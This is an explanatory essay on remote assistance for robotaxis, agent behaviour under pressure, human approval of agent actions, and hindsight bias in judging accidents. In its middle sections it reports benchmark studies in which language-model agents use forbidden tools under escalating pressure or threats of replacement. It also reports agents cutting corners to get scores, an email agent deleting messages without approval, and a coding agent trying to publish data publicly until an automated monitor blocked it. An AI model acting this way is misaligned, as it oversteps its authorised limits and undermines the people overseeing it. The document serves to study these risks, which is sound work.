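Some Waymo staff in the United States can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane, but they had never done so outside training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Tesla's staff have more control and can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

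All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. This case shows that the car can't always catch an agent's mistake, but not how often it misses one.

The report discusses connection delay at length. For Waymo, the delay is typically 150 milliseconds one way to agents in the United States and 250 to those abroad. When a stationary car is waiting for help, the extra tenth of a second is trivial compared with the time it may wait for a free agent. The delay would matter a great deal if the agents were steering.

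### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. But in uncertain cases, a car may send a request for a remote agent to confirm that it should go, and it waits at the junction until it gets an answer.

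In a filing to the Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that some lights were out by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above usual and agents took longer to respond. Some cars sat at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its taxi service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or send them back to depots.

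Waymo's cars crossed junctions where the traffic lights were out more than 7,000 times that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Only 829 Waymo cars operated there, so many must have stopped more than once, though some news and city accounts describe the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

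Dividing one figure by the other would not give a valid failure rate, because some of the long stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and a crossing may still count as successful if the car waited ten minutes first. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the others, about 60 in all, staff, tow trucks or emergency crews had to remove the car.

The county's transport authority reports that a few Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut (SFCTA, 2026). KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) adds that an emergency dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline spent 53 minutes on hold.

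### Why the requests backed up

A system like this can fail suddenly. Suppose ten agents each take an average of 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If requests arrive at random, averaging 15 a minute, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 4 seconds. If 25 arrive each minute, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes.

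In this example, two-thirds more requests lengthen the wait from a few seconds to a quarter of an hour. Real queues would grow differently. A waiting car sends no new requests, which slows the growth, but it can block other cars and cause them to send requests too.

A company can manage with few agents as long as its cars need help at different times. A power cut presents hundreds of cars with the same problem at once, much as overheating affected several of Starliner's thrusters together. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may mean moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the software and the agents handle each car separately.

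Whether a car should ask also depends on the length of the queue for a remote agent. Suppose an agent's check at a dark junction prevents an average of 0.05 units of harm, and a car blocking the junction causes 0.02 units of harm a minute. Asking is then worthwhile if the answer comes within two and a half minutes. If the wait is longer, the car should cross without asking or, if there is room, pull over. A rule that always requires confirmation therefore works on an ordinary day but does more harm than good at the same junction when the queue is long.

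Cars may still have good reason to ask a person during a large power cut. Dark junctions are probably more dangerous then, because other drivers may not take turns and police officers may be directing traffic by hand. To judge how useful the checks were, we would need to know how often an agent told a car not to go. The companies wouldn't tell Markey's office even how often their cars ask for help.

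Waymo decided that its cars had been requesting confirmation too often. It said it had introduced the requests out of caution when its service was new, and that it was adapting them to its larger fleet. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars there more context and reduces requests. A sudden rise in requests about unlit traffic lights also triggers an internal alert, so that staff can act sooner than on 20 December, when nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service.

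These changes address the cause of this particular backlog. An earthquake or a flood could make hundreds of cars request help at once for a different reason. Marking a power cut on the map wouldn't help then, and neither would the internal alert if it counts only requests about traffic lights. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but it wouldn't say how many people it had added.

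### What regulators asked for in 2026

City officials at the hearing wanted Waymo to respond faster to emergency crews and to stop relying on them to move its cars. The fire and emergency departments also recommended that the cars automatically receive the city's notices to avoid an area, but Waymo's representative wouldn't promise this. California had already passed a law requiring companies to have, from 1 July 2026, a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. Waymo had apologised for the disruption, but it told the Public Utilities Commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its current rule review.

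In a letter to developers on 8 July, the federal regulator, NHTSA (2026), described a pattern of driverless cars entering active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. It rejected the idea that these were rare cases that developers could be excused for missing. It told developers to prioritize the problem, said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions, and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those that did not address serious safety problems. The letter set no technical requirement, such as a maximum time for clearing a lane.

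NHTSA wrote that driverless cars must "get out of the way" of emergency crews. The demand is reasonable, but if Koopman is right about Cruise, similar pressure may have contributed to a design that moved the car before anyone had checked underneath it. Koopman's condition would still let a car clear a junction for an ambulance in most cases. After a collision, the car should not move until the location of every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is known, including anyone who might be under it.

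## Language-model agents working to a deadline

A language model only produces text, so an AI agent built on one also needs an ordinary program to carry out the model's requests. The program sends the model instructions, a task and a list of software tools, such as one for searching files. The model returns a message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the text and sends all of it back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit on time or steps.

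Sometimes the approved tool keeps failing, and the agent's instructions forbid a quicker one that would finish the job. Using the forbidden tool is the risky option. The cautious options are to keep trying the approved tool or to stop and report that the job isn't done.

As a deadline approaches, the cautious option becomes less likely to succeed in time. Suppose each attempt with the approved tool takes 15 seconds and has a 30% chance of working. With a minute left, the agent can make four attempts, and the chance that at least one works is 76%. With 15 seconds left, it can make only one, and the chance is 30%. But the deadline doesn't make a forbidden tool any less dangerous, and the agent isn't entitled to accept that danger, because someone with more authority has already refused to.

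### A forbidden tool and rising pressure

In late 2025, researchers from Scale AI, the University of Maryland and other institutions measured how often agents use a forbidden tool in 979 simulated workplace scenarios (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, *PropensityBench*, 2025). The scenarios cover four areas: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and AI systems that copy themselves or extend their own reach.

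In each scenario, the agent has to collect some information before it can use the approved tool, while the forbidden tool needs none. The instructions name the forbidden tool and describe the harm it would do. The approved tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault lies elsewhere in the system and not in its request. The agent can therefore finish the task only by using the forbidden tool.

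Each run goes as follows:

1. The agent receives the task and has up to 12 turns to send messages or use tools.
2. If it hasn't used the forbidden tool, it receives a message that puts pressure on it to finish, and has another 12 turns.
3. This repeats, with stronger messages from more senior people, until the agent uses the forbidden tool or has received 12 messages.

An agent can give up on the task, but the next message still arrives and the run continues. Using the forbidden tool once counts as a failure.

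In each run, the agent receives messages that apply one of six kinds of pressure: a closer deadline, growing financial losses, shrinking computing resources, a threat to replace the agent, an offer of more power, or an indication that nobody is likely to notice what it does. The table shows how often each model used the forbidden tool.

| Model | No pressure | Average of all six kinds | Time pressure |
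|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 15.9% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 20.1% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 67.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 68.6% |
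| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| Average | 18.6% | 46.9% | 46.4% |

When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models correctly answered "no" more than 99% of the time.

### How much of this is the deadline?

Time pressure had about the same effect as the other kinds of pressure, whose averages ranged from 42.8% for offers of power to 49.0% for financial losses. But the 46.4% reflects more than the deadline. As the deadline in the messages shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, the predicted damage from delay also increases, progress reports are due more often, and the senders are more senior.

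The agents under pressure also had more chances to fail, with up to 156 turns instead of 12. Even if pressure had no effect, an agent with an independent 5% chance of using the forbidden tool in each round would fail in 5% of one-round runs and 49% of thirteen-round runs.

The timing of the failures suggests that repetition doesn't fully explain them. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in about 4% of scenarios before the first message and in another 27% between the first message and the second. Something about the first message probably caused that jump, but its urgency is unlikely to be the cause, since it is the mildest of the messages. A neutral request for a progress report might have had some of the same effect.

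### Stated deadlines and real ones

The deadlines in *PropensityBench* appeared only in the messages sent to the agent. An agent told that it had an hour left could spend any amount of time on each turn. A language model also has no internal clock, so it can track elapsed time only if the program running it provides the time.

An enforced time limit cuts the agent off whether or not the model knows about it. *Late but Valuable* (2026) measured how many of a language model's answers arrived within 2.1 seconds. When the model answered directly, 96% to 98% arrived in time, compared with only 18% to 51% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The answers with the longest reasoning showed the largest gains in value, but none arrived in time.

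In *JevSpawn* (2026), agents played the number puzzle 2048. With no time limit, increasing the number of rounds from 36 to 108 raised the average score from 315 to 1,102. With a five-minute limit, 85% of the 108-round games ran out of time and scored zero, which brought the average down to 125.

An agent with a time limit therefore has to judge when more thinking is no longer worthwhile, as the medical program Protos did. Current models do this unreliably. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) had models negotiate against a real clock, and models told the deadline only once did worse than models given time updates. Telling models to keep track of the time themselves improved the results of GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 but worsened those of GPT-5-mini.

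Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, argue that real shortages of time, steps or working tools pressure an agent differently than urgent wording does. In a preliminary test, they had travel-planning agents work for more than 50 steps instead of the usual 10 to 20, and in another version they made the tools unreliable. Both changes made the agents break more of the trip's rules, especially explicit ones such as the budget. Jiang and Tang see this as evidence that pressure can arise without an urgent message, but an agent that lost track of the budget after 50 steps would produce the same result.

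### Newer models

Scale AI's *PropensityBench* leaderboard, last updated in November 2025, lists only the twelve models in the table, all of which are now old. The clearest 2026 experiment that tested deadlines alone used a newer model but measured the quality of its work, not whether it broke rules.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 long engineering tasks with a stated limit of either four or eight hours. With the eight-hour limit, Opus scored 14.3 points higher (out of 100) on designing an aircraft and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges. No run reached its limit, and most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With the four-hour limit, Opus often stopped work on the aircraft after about an hour. The stated deadline alone therefore led Opus to do less work, but not to take a forbidden shortcut. Another model, GLM-5.3, worked for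 the same time and scored the same on the aircraft task whether its stated limit was eight or sixteen hours.

Across all 14 models in *OWE-Bench*, agents tried to get a score without doing the engineering in 1.3% of 2,912 trials. This doesn't show that newer models resist pressure better, because nobody offered these agents a forbidden tool or sent them escalating messages.

Other tests show that newer models still break rules when following them would mean failing. ZDNet Korea's *AI 에이전트도 '실적 압박' 받으면 꼼수 쓴다* ("AI agents cut corners under performance pressure too") describes a McGill University test in which agents had performance targets. The rate of serious violations ranged from 1.3% to 71.4% across 12 models, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest rate. Raconteur's *AI agents ‘consistently’ violate EU law* reports on office tasks that agents couldn't complete legally and that apparently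 had no deadline. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.7, complied with the law in only 54% of cases.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found much less misbehaviour at first. Models typically took no unsanctioned actions in the first versions of the tests, and the researchers had to change the tests to produce some. They then independently varied 12 features of the situation, not including deadlines, across 23 models. The features with the largest effects included giving the agent a goal of its own, putting that goal in conflict with what people wanted, and telling it to act independently.

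One likely reason for the different rates is that most of the institute's agents could do their jobs without breaking a rule, whereas the agents in *PropensityBench* could not. Having no permitted way to finish a job may therefore matter more than a deadline. Instructions to keep going may also matter, since *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that they can override a coding agent's decision to stop. In one example, a user asked an agent to make private downloads public, and the agent recognised that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing.

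### Is *PropensityBench* a fair test?

The scenarios are artificial. Real tools often recover after failing, and a real manager who has heard that a job can't be done safely would not usually send eleven more messages. The language models that wrote the scenarios also included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which the researchers then tested.

Sehwag and colleagues reply that 54 reviewers from 13 countries checked the scenarios for realism, and that deadlines and shortages are common in real work. They call the benchmark a stress test rather than a jailbreak (an attempt to trick a model past its safeguards) because they wrote the messages in advance and didn't adapt them to the model's answers. They accept that real tools in an isolated environment would be more realistic. Their reply is convincing for the individual messages but less so for the whole run, because an agent that refuses only gets more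 pressure.

In real work, an agent can try a dangerous substitute when a tool fails, even without escalating messages. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and its coding agent tried to publish the report on a public website instead. An automatic check blocked it. One case doesn't show how often this happens.

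Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and a tool that always fails beside a forbidden one that would work is a strong hint. A model that notices might behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it assumes that nothing is real, so the test could understate or overstate how often models break rules in real use. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by giving agents ordinary-looking computer work. In one task, the agent must submit a computing job before a deadline and could use an account that isn't assigned to it. The researchers change one condition at a time, such as whether the official route is blocked, to see how it affects the agent's behaviour.

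A third objection is that choosing a tool with a dangerous label isn't the same as causing harm. The tools do nothing, and many of the models couldn't carry out the real action. Sehwag and colleagues reply that they set out to measure a model's inclination separately from its ability, because a model could gain the ability later. This is a good reason to run the test, but the results don't show how much damage an agent would do.

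The forbidden tools' alarming names may make the models look safer than they are, since dangerous commands in real software rarely have such names. When the researchers gave the tools harmless-sounding names but kept the warnings, the average failure rate rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, and o4-mini's rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

### How people approve an agent's actions

Users can tell an agent to ask before it acts, but that instruction is only text, just as a stated deadline is. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an email agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction when it condensed its text to make room. It began deleting emails without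 her approval. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

A program can enforce approval by refusing to run a command until the user agrees. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can work this way, and Anthropic says users approve 97% of its requests. Most commands are safe, so that figure doesn't by itself show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it.

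The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline approval fatigue. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since even fresh testers missed most of the commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an ordinary user.

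The experiment counted earlier requests but didn't measure how fast they arrived. Faster requests would probably make things worse, since hurried people in the driving simulator followed the computer's suggestions more often. The pace may rise as people run more agents at once. An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open and reviews actions one by one only when the work affects other teams.

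Having a person check every command also takes a lot of time for little protection. Suppose one command in 500 is dangerous and each check takes 10 seconds. The person then spends about 83 minutes checking for every dangerous command that comes up. If they catch only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, they spend about ten hours checking for each one they stop.

In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for individual and team subscribers so that a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. If the second system blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In the experiment, the second system blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. Anthropic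 has a commercial interest in this result, and its figures don't show how many harmless commands the system blocked.

Many users had stopped checking each command the agent proposed. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created standing permissions for system commands, most of which were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests turned off. These users accepted the risk before they knew what the agent would propose, just as the author of an emergency procedure accepts risk before an emergency occurs.

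People are more willing to object when an agent asks about something larger. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, though many of those rejections are probably about preference rather than danger. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Review is more likely to work if the requests are rare enough for people to read them.

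## Judging the choice afterwards

People usually judge an emergency decision after they know how it ended. Knowing the outcome can make a poor decision look sound if it ended well, or make the danger look more obvious than it was if it ended badly. Investigators try to correct for this by estimating what would have happened with a different choice or a different driver, but their estimates depend heavily on their assumptions.

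### How much one outcome shows

Suppose an airline has prudent captains, whose policy fails in 5% of emergencies, and reckless captains, whose policy fails in 20%. An investigator reviewing one emergency initially thinks the captain is equally likely to be either kind.

If the flight ends well, the investigator learns very little about whether the captain was prudent or reckless. Prudent captains succeed 95% of the time and reckless ones 80%, so a success is only about 1.19 times as likely with a prudent captain (0.95/0.80). It raises the chance that the captain is prudent from 50% to about 54%. A failure is four times as likely with a reckless captain (0.20/0.05), and it lowers that chance from 50% to 20%. It takes about eight successes to offset one failure.

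Even a failure doesn't prove that a captain was reckless, because prudent captains also fail and may be far more common. If 900 of 1,000 captains are prudent and every captain has one emergency, failure rates of 5% for prudent captains and 20% for reckless ones would produce about 45 failures among the prudent and 20 among the reckless, so most of the captains who fail will have followed the better policy.

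In the worst emergencies, the outcome is almost no evidence of whether the choice was good. If the best option fails 40% of the time and a poor one fails 50% of the time, success is only 1.2 times as likely with the best option, and failure is only 1.25 times as likely with the poor one.

A short run of successes isn't much better evidence than a single success. Under the statistical "rule of three", the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. A policy with failure rate p gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so a higher rate would probably have produced a failure.

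The Space Shuttle flew 24 missions before Challenger broke up in January 1986. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a loss rate as high as one in eight flights. The programme eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. Cars need far longer records because fatal crashes are rare per mile. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers.

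A success might also have happened whatever the operator decided, which is why Tom Holloway was reluctant to say that Jenny Howard had saved Challenger in 1985. Investigators can learn more by studying how close an event came to disaster, as NASA did when it classified Starliner's flight as a serious mishap even though nobody was hurt.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. He told one group nothing about the outcome and told each of the other four groups that a different ending had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the account.

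Students who hadn't heard an ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, compared with 57% among those who had heard that the British won. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% and 38%. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and they still gave the ending they had heard too high a probability.

This bias can make a sound decision look like a violation of the threshold rule. If flooding the vessel in the chemical plant had a 6% chance of cracking it, an operator who flooded it stayed within the 10% limit. An investigator who knows that the vessel cracked might put the chance at 12% and conclude that the operator should have vented.

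Outcome bias affects how people judge the decision itself. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reported five studies in which undergraduates rated medical decisions and gambles after learning the outcomes. In one case, a surgeon operates on a 55-year-old man with heart disease, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Students rated the decision from +3 (clearly correct) to −3 (clearly wrong). They tended to rate decisions higher when the outcome was good.

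The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so they couldn't learn anything more about the quality of the decision from its outcome. The students the researchers asked said that outcomes shouldn't count, but outcomes still affected their ratings.

The first of these studies had only 20 participants, each of whom rated the same decisions with both good and bad outcomes. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). Each person saw only one version of a decision, and the outcome still affected their ratings.

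In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch tested whether outcome bias results from hindsight bias, so that a decision looks worse after a bad ending because failure then seems to have been likely. They found that the two effects were independent. If that holds for accidents, an investigator who carefully reconstructs the odds the operator faced may still judge the decision too harshly. A safer method is to give reviewers the facts without the ending. This is rarely possible after a famous crash, but a company could do it when reviewing its own near misses.

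### Do people judge machines more harshly?

Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) concludes that people have so far held robots to a higher standard than themselves. Experimental results are more mixed.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) asked people about cars with two drivers, one in charge and one able to step in. Either could be a person or a machine. When a person and a machine shared control, and the main driver made a mistake that the other failed to correct, participants blamed the machine less. The Tempe crash was such a case, since Uber's software failed and its operator didn't step in. People may therefore blame the manufacturer too little for crashes like this.

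In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues gave participants a story in which either a repairman or a robot could save four miners by diverting a train towards one other person. Participants blamed the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing.

These experiments cover different situations, so they don't contradict each other, but they give little support to a general rule that people judge machines more harshly than humans. Judgments also depend on the action chosen. Meder and colleagues found that the outcome affected people's opinion of a car's swerve much more than their opinion of its braking.

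### What a counterfactual simulation assumes

Because the outcome is weak evidence of whether the choice was good, investigators often use counterfactual simulation. They reconstruct the event, replace one action and calculate what would have happened. For a person's action, they have to decide how long the person would take to act, what the person would know, and how everyone else would behave.

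The 35-second delay in the Flight 1549 simulation was one such decision. Regulators must make similar decisions for cars. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves within a motorway lane, includes two models of a competent and careful driver. If the modelled driver would avoid a crash, the crash counts as preventable, and the self-driving car should avoid it too.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both simulated drivers on 38 real near-crashes on American roads. In each, another car cut in front of a driver, who braked in time. The researchers removed the braking, kept the driver's car at a constant speed and let each simulated driver brake instead.

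The first simulated driver notices a lane change only when the other car has moved 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and it doesn't brake until the cars are less than 2 seconds from colliding. The second predicts where both cars are going and brakes in proportion to the danger.

| Compared with the real driver | Fixed delay | Path prediction |
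|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Never braked, no crash | 4 | 0 |

The fixed-delay driver typically braked half a second later than the real one. Braking was necessary to avoid a collision in 24 of the 38 events, and the fixed-delay driver crashed in three of them. It crashed when the other car moved sideways quickly, because the fixed-delay driver's reaction time is the same however urgent the situation is. The path-prediction driver typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the real one, and in one event it braked for a car two lanes away.

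A manufacturer could therefore call a crash unpreventable by using the first simulated driver and preventable by using the second. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first isn't competent enough and the second is too careful. The real drivers' perfect record somewhat overstates their skill, because the researchers selected near-crashes in which braking had worked. They recommend testing simulated drivers on crashes as well.

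The simulation also kept the other car on its original path, whatever the simulated driver did. This is reasonable for a second or two, but a driver who notices someone braking hard might abandon the lane change. The longer a simulation runs, the less likely everyone else would still have behaved as they did. When Waymo simulates what its car would have done if a test driver hadn't taken over, it runs the simulation for only a few seconds, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020).

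Some results depend less on these assumptions. *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes* (2017) used data from 34 rear-end crashes to estimate how many a collision warning or automatic braking would have prevented. The estimate for warnings changed greatly with how the driver's response was modelled, but the estimate for automatic braking hardly changed, because automatic braking doesn't need the driver to respond. The NTSB's simulations of the Washington collision are more like the estimate for warnings, because they depend on pilots obeying.

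Researchers also have to choose the speeds, distances and pass criteria. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) shows that the numbers used to describe the UN regulation's scenarios affect the results, by an amount that depends on the simulated driver and the pass criteria. A simulation is therefore most useful when researchers report how the result changes over a plausible range of assumptions, because a single result can hide the fact that one choice decided it.

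### A simulated driver that gets surprised

Waymo and Delft University of Technology have built a simulated driver intended to behave more like a person. Waymo calls it the Reference Driver, or ReD, and uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2026) describes the simulated driver.

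The model is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that living things act to reduce a quantity called free energy. Free energy roughly measures how far their observations differ from what they expect and prefer. A driver expects and prefers to stay in lane, keep moving and not hit anything. When an oncoming car crosses the centre line, a collision becomes likely and free energy rises, so the driver looks for a plan that would lower it.

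The simulated driver repeats these steps many times during an encounter:

1. It estimates the other vehicle's position and speed from the angle the vehicle fills in its view and how quickly that angle is growing. It can't detect very slow growth, so it takes longer to notice that a distant car is braking.
2. It predicts many paths the other vehicle might take. It treats paths that break traffic rules as less likely, unless the other vehicle has already started breaking one.
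3. It works out how badly its current plan suits those predictions and adds the result to a running total of surprise.
4. If the total reaches a threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans and chooses the one with the lowest expected free energy. Otherwise, it continues with the current plan.
5. It carries out the next action, with some human limits. Moving a foot from one pedal to the other takes 0.2 seconds, for example.

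The third step makes the reaction time depend on the danger. If the threshold is 6 and surprise grows by 1 every tenth of a second, the driver looks for a new plan after 0.6 seconds. If surprise grows twice as fast, the driver does so after 0.3 seconds. The driver in UN Regulation 157 reacts after a fixed delay, regardless of the danger.

In one simulation, the driver followed another car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) with a gap of 1.5 seconds. It took 0.6 seconds to detect that the other car was braking, another 0.6 for surprise to reach the threshold, and 0.2 to move the foot, so the driver began to slow down after 1.4 seconds.

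Expected free energy has two parts. The first covers what the driver wants, including avoiding collisions, staying in lane, keeping up speed and not braking or steering harshly. The second favors plans that would provide useful information. Removing the second part made little difference in these tests, because a driver could do little to find out what the other vehicle would do. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that without this part, the model resembles an existing engineering method. The results therefore support the model's particular mechanisms more than they support active inference as a theory of the mind.

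### How well it matches people

The researchers compared the model with human drivers in three kinds of conflict. They adjusted its settings by hand to fit the first two, then used the same settings for the third.

| Conflict | What people did | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes | Reacted more slowly when the gap was longer, and braked harder when the danger was greater | Followed both patterns closely |
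| An oncoming car enters the lane | Mostly escaped when it crossed steeply or only slightly, but mostly collided when it came straight at them | Showed the same pattern, with similar median reaction times |
| A car turns right into the lane without giving way | Mostly escaped if it had first stopped, but often collided if it hadn't | Showed the same pattern, with median reaction times generally within 0.2 seconds |

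The third row is the best evidence, because the researchers hadn't fitted the model to those data. But the test was small, with 26 people in each version of the conflict, all using a driving simulator in Canada. The model also reacted more consistently than people do. About a tenth of the people collided with the non-stopping car without any noticeable reaction, perhaps because they were distracted, which the model doesn't account for.

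The model also typically steered at least half a second later than people did when the oncoming car entered the lane only slightly.

The model also makes predictions that nobody has properly tested. When the car ahead brakes, the model mostly brakes at low speeds and swerves at high speeds, and at 54 km/h it brakes more often when the gap is longer. Earlier studies broadly agree but aren't detailed enough to check this pattern. The model reacts in about one second for any gap between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds and collides only when the gap is 0.5 seconds, but the human data don't cover gaps that short. Schumann and colleagues haven't tested the model with several other road users at once or, for conflicts that involve steering, outside Britain and North America.

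To find out which parts of the model mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. In one version, the simulated driver predicted the oncoming car's path without uncertainty. This version never hit the oncoming car, while the full model collided in 82% of runs when the car came straight at it.

The version without uncertainty did well because the oncoming car continued as predicted, which makes it seem like the better driver. If the oncoming driver had turned back into the correct lane, the same early swerve could have caused a collision. An investigator who asks why a driver didn't simply swerve may be making the same mistake of relying on hindsight, since the driver didn't know which way the other car would go.

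ReD's close match to people is a problem when the model serves as a safety standard. Waymo describes it as a careful and competent driver, but the published tests compare it with volunteers in simulators and drivers from earlier studies, and the researchers don't show that these people were more careful than average. A car that outperforms ReD when another car comes straight at it has outperformed a driver who usually crashes in that situation. That may be a fair standard if no careful person could do better, but this claim needs separate evidence.

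### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), says she had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that car and a large SUV in front of it.

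Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. The company says that, based on its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so the difference matters for a child.

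The company's statement, which appeared more than four months before the ReD paper, doesn't name the model. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman links the claim to an earlier Waymo model called NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. The model estimates when such a driver would react.

If the car and the human driver both brake at 8 m/s², the car needs about 3.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the human needs about 1.2 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The claim therefore holds only if the human starts braking about 2 metres later than the car, which is a delay of just over a quarter of a second at 17 mph.

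A computer could quite plausibly react a quarter of a second faster than an attentive person. But the 14 mph figure depends heavily on when the person is assumed to brake. The impact speed would be about 10 mph if the person braked 0.15 seconds sooner than Waymo's model assumes, and about 17 mph if they braked 0.15 seconds later.

The speed before the child appeared matters even more. The table shows what would happen at three starting speeds if she appeared in the same place each time and the person took one second to start braking.

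| Speed when the child appears | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 8 mph |
| 13 mph | The car stops before reaching her |

On these assumptions, a person driving 2 mph slower would have done nearly as well as Waymo's car, and one driving 4 mph slower wouldn't have hit her. Koopman's main criticism is that a careful person would have responded to the school drop-off before any child ran out. Koopman told Axios that such a driver might have chosen another route.

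In Waymo's defence, 17 mph was well below the 25 mph limit, and many parents probably drive faster than that on the same street. But the collision happened only about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond a 15 mph zone. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the regulator is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the surroundings and whether it kept to posted speed limits. In March, the NTSB had not yet determined the cause.

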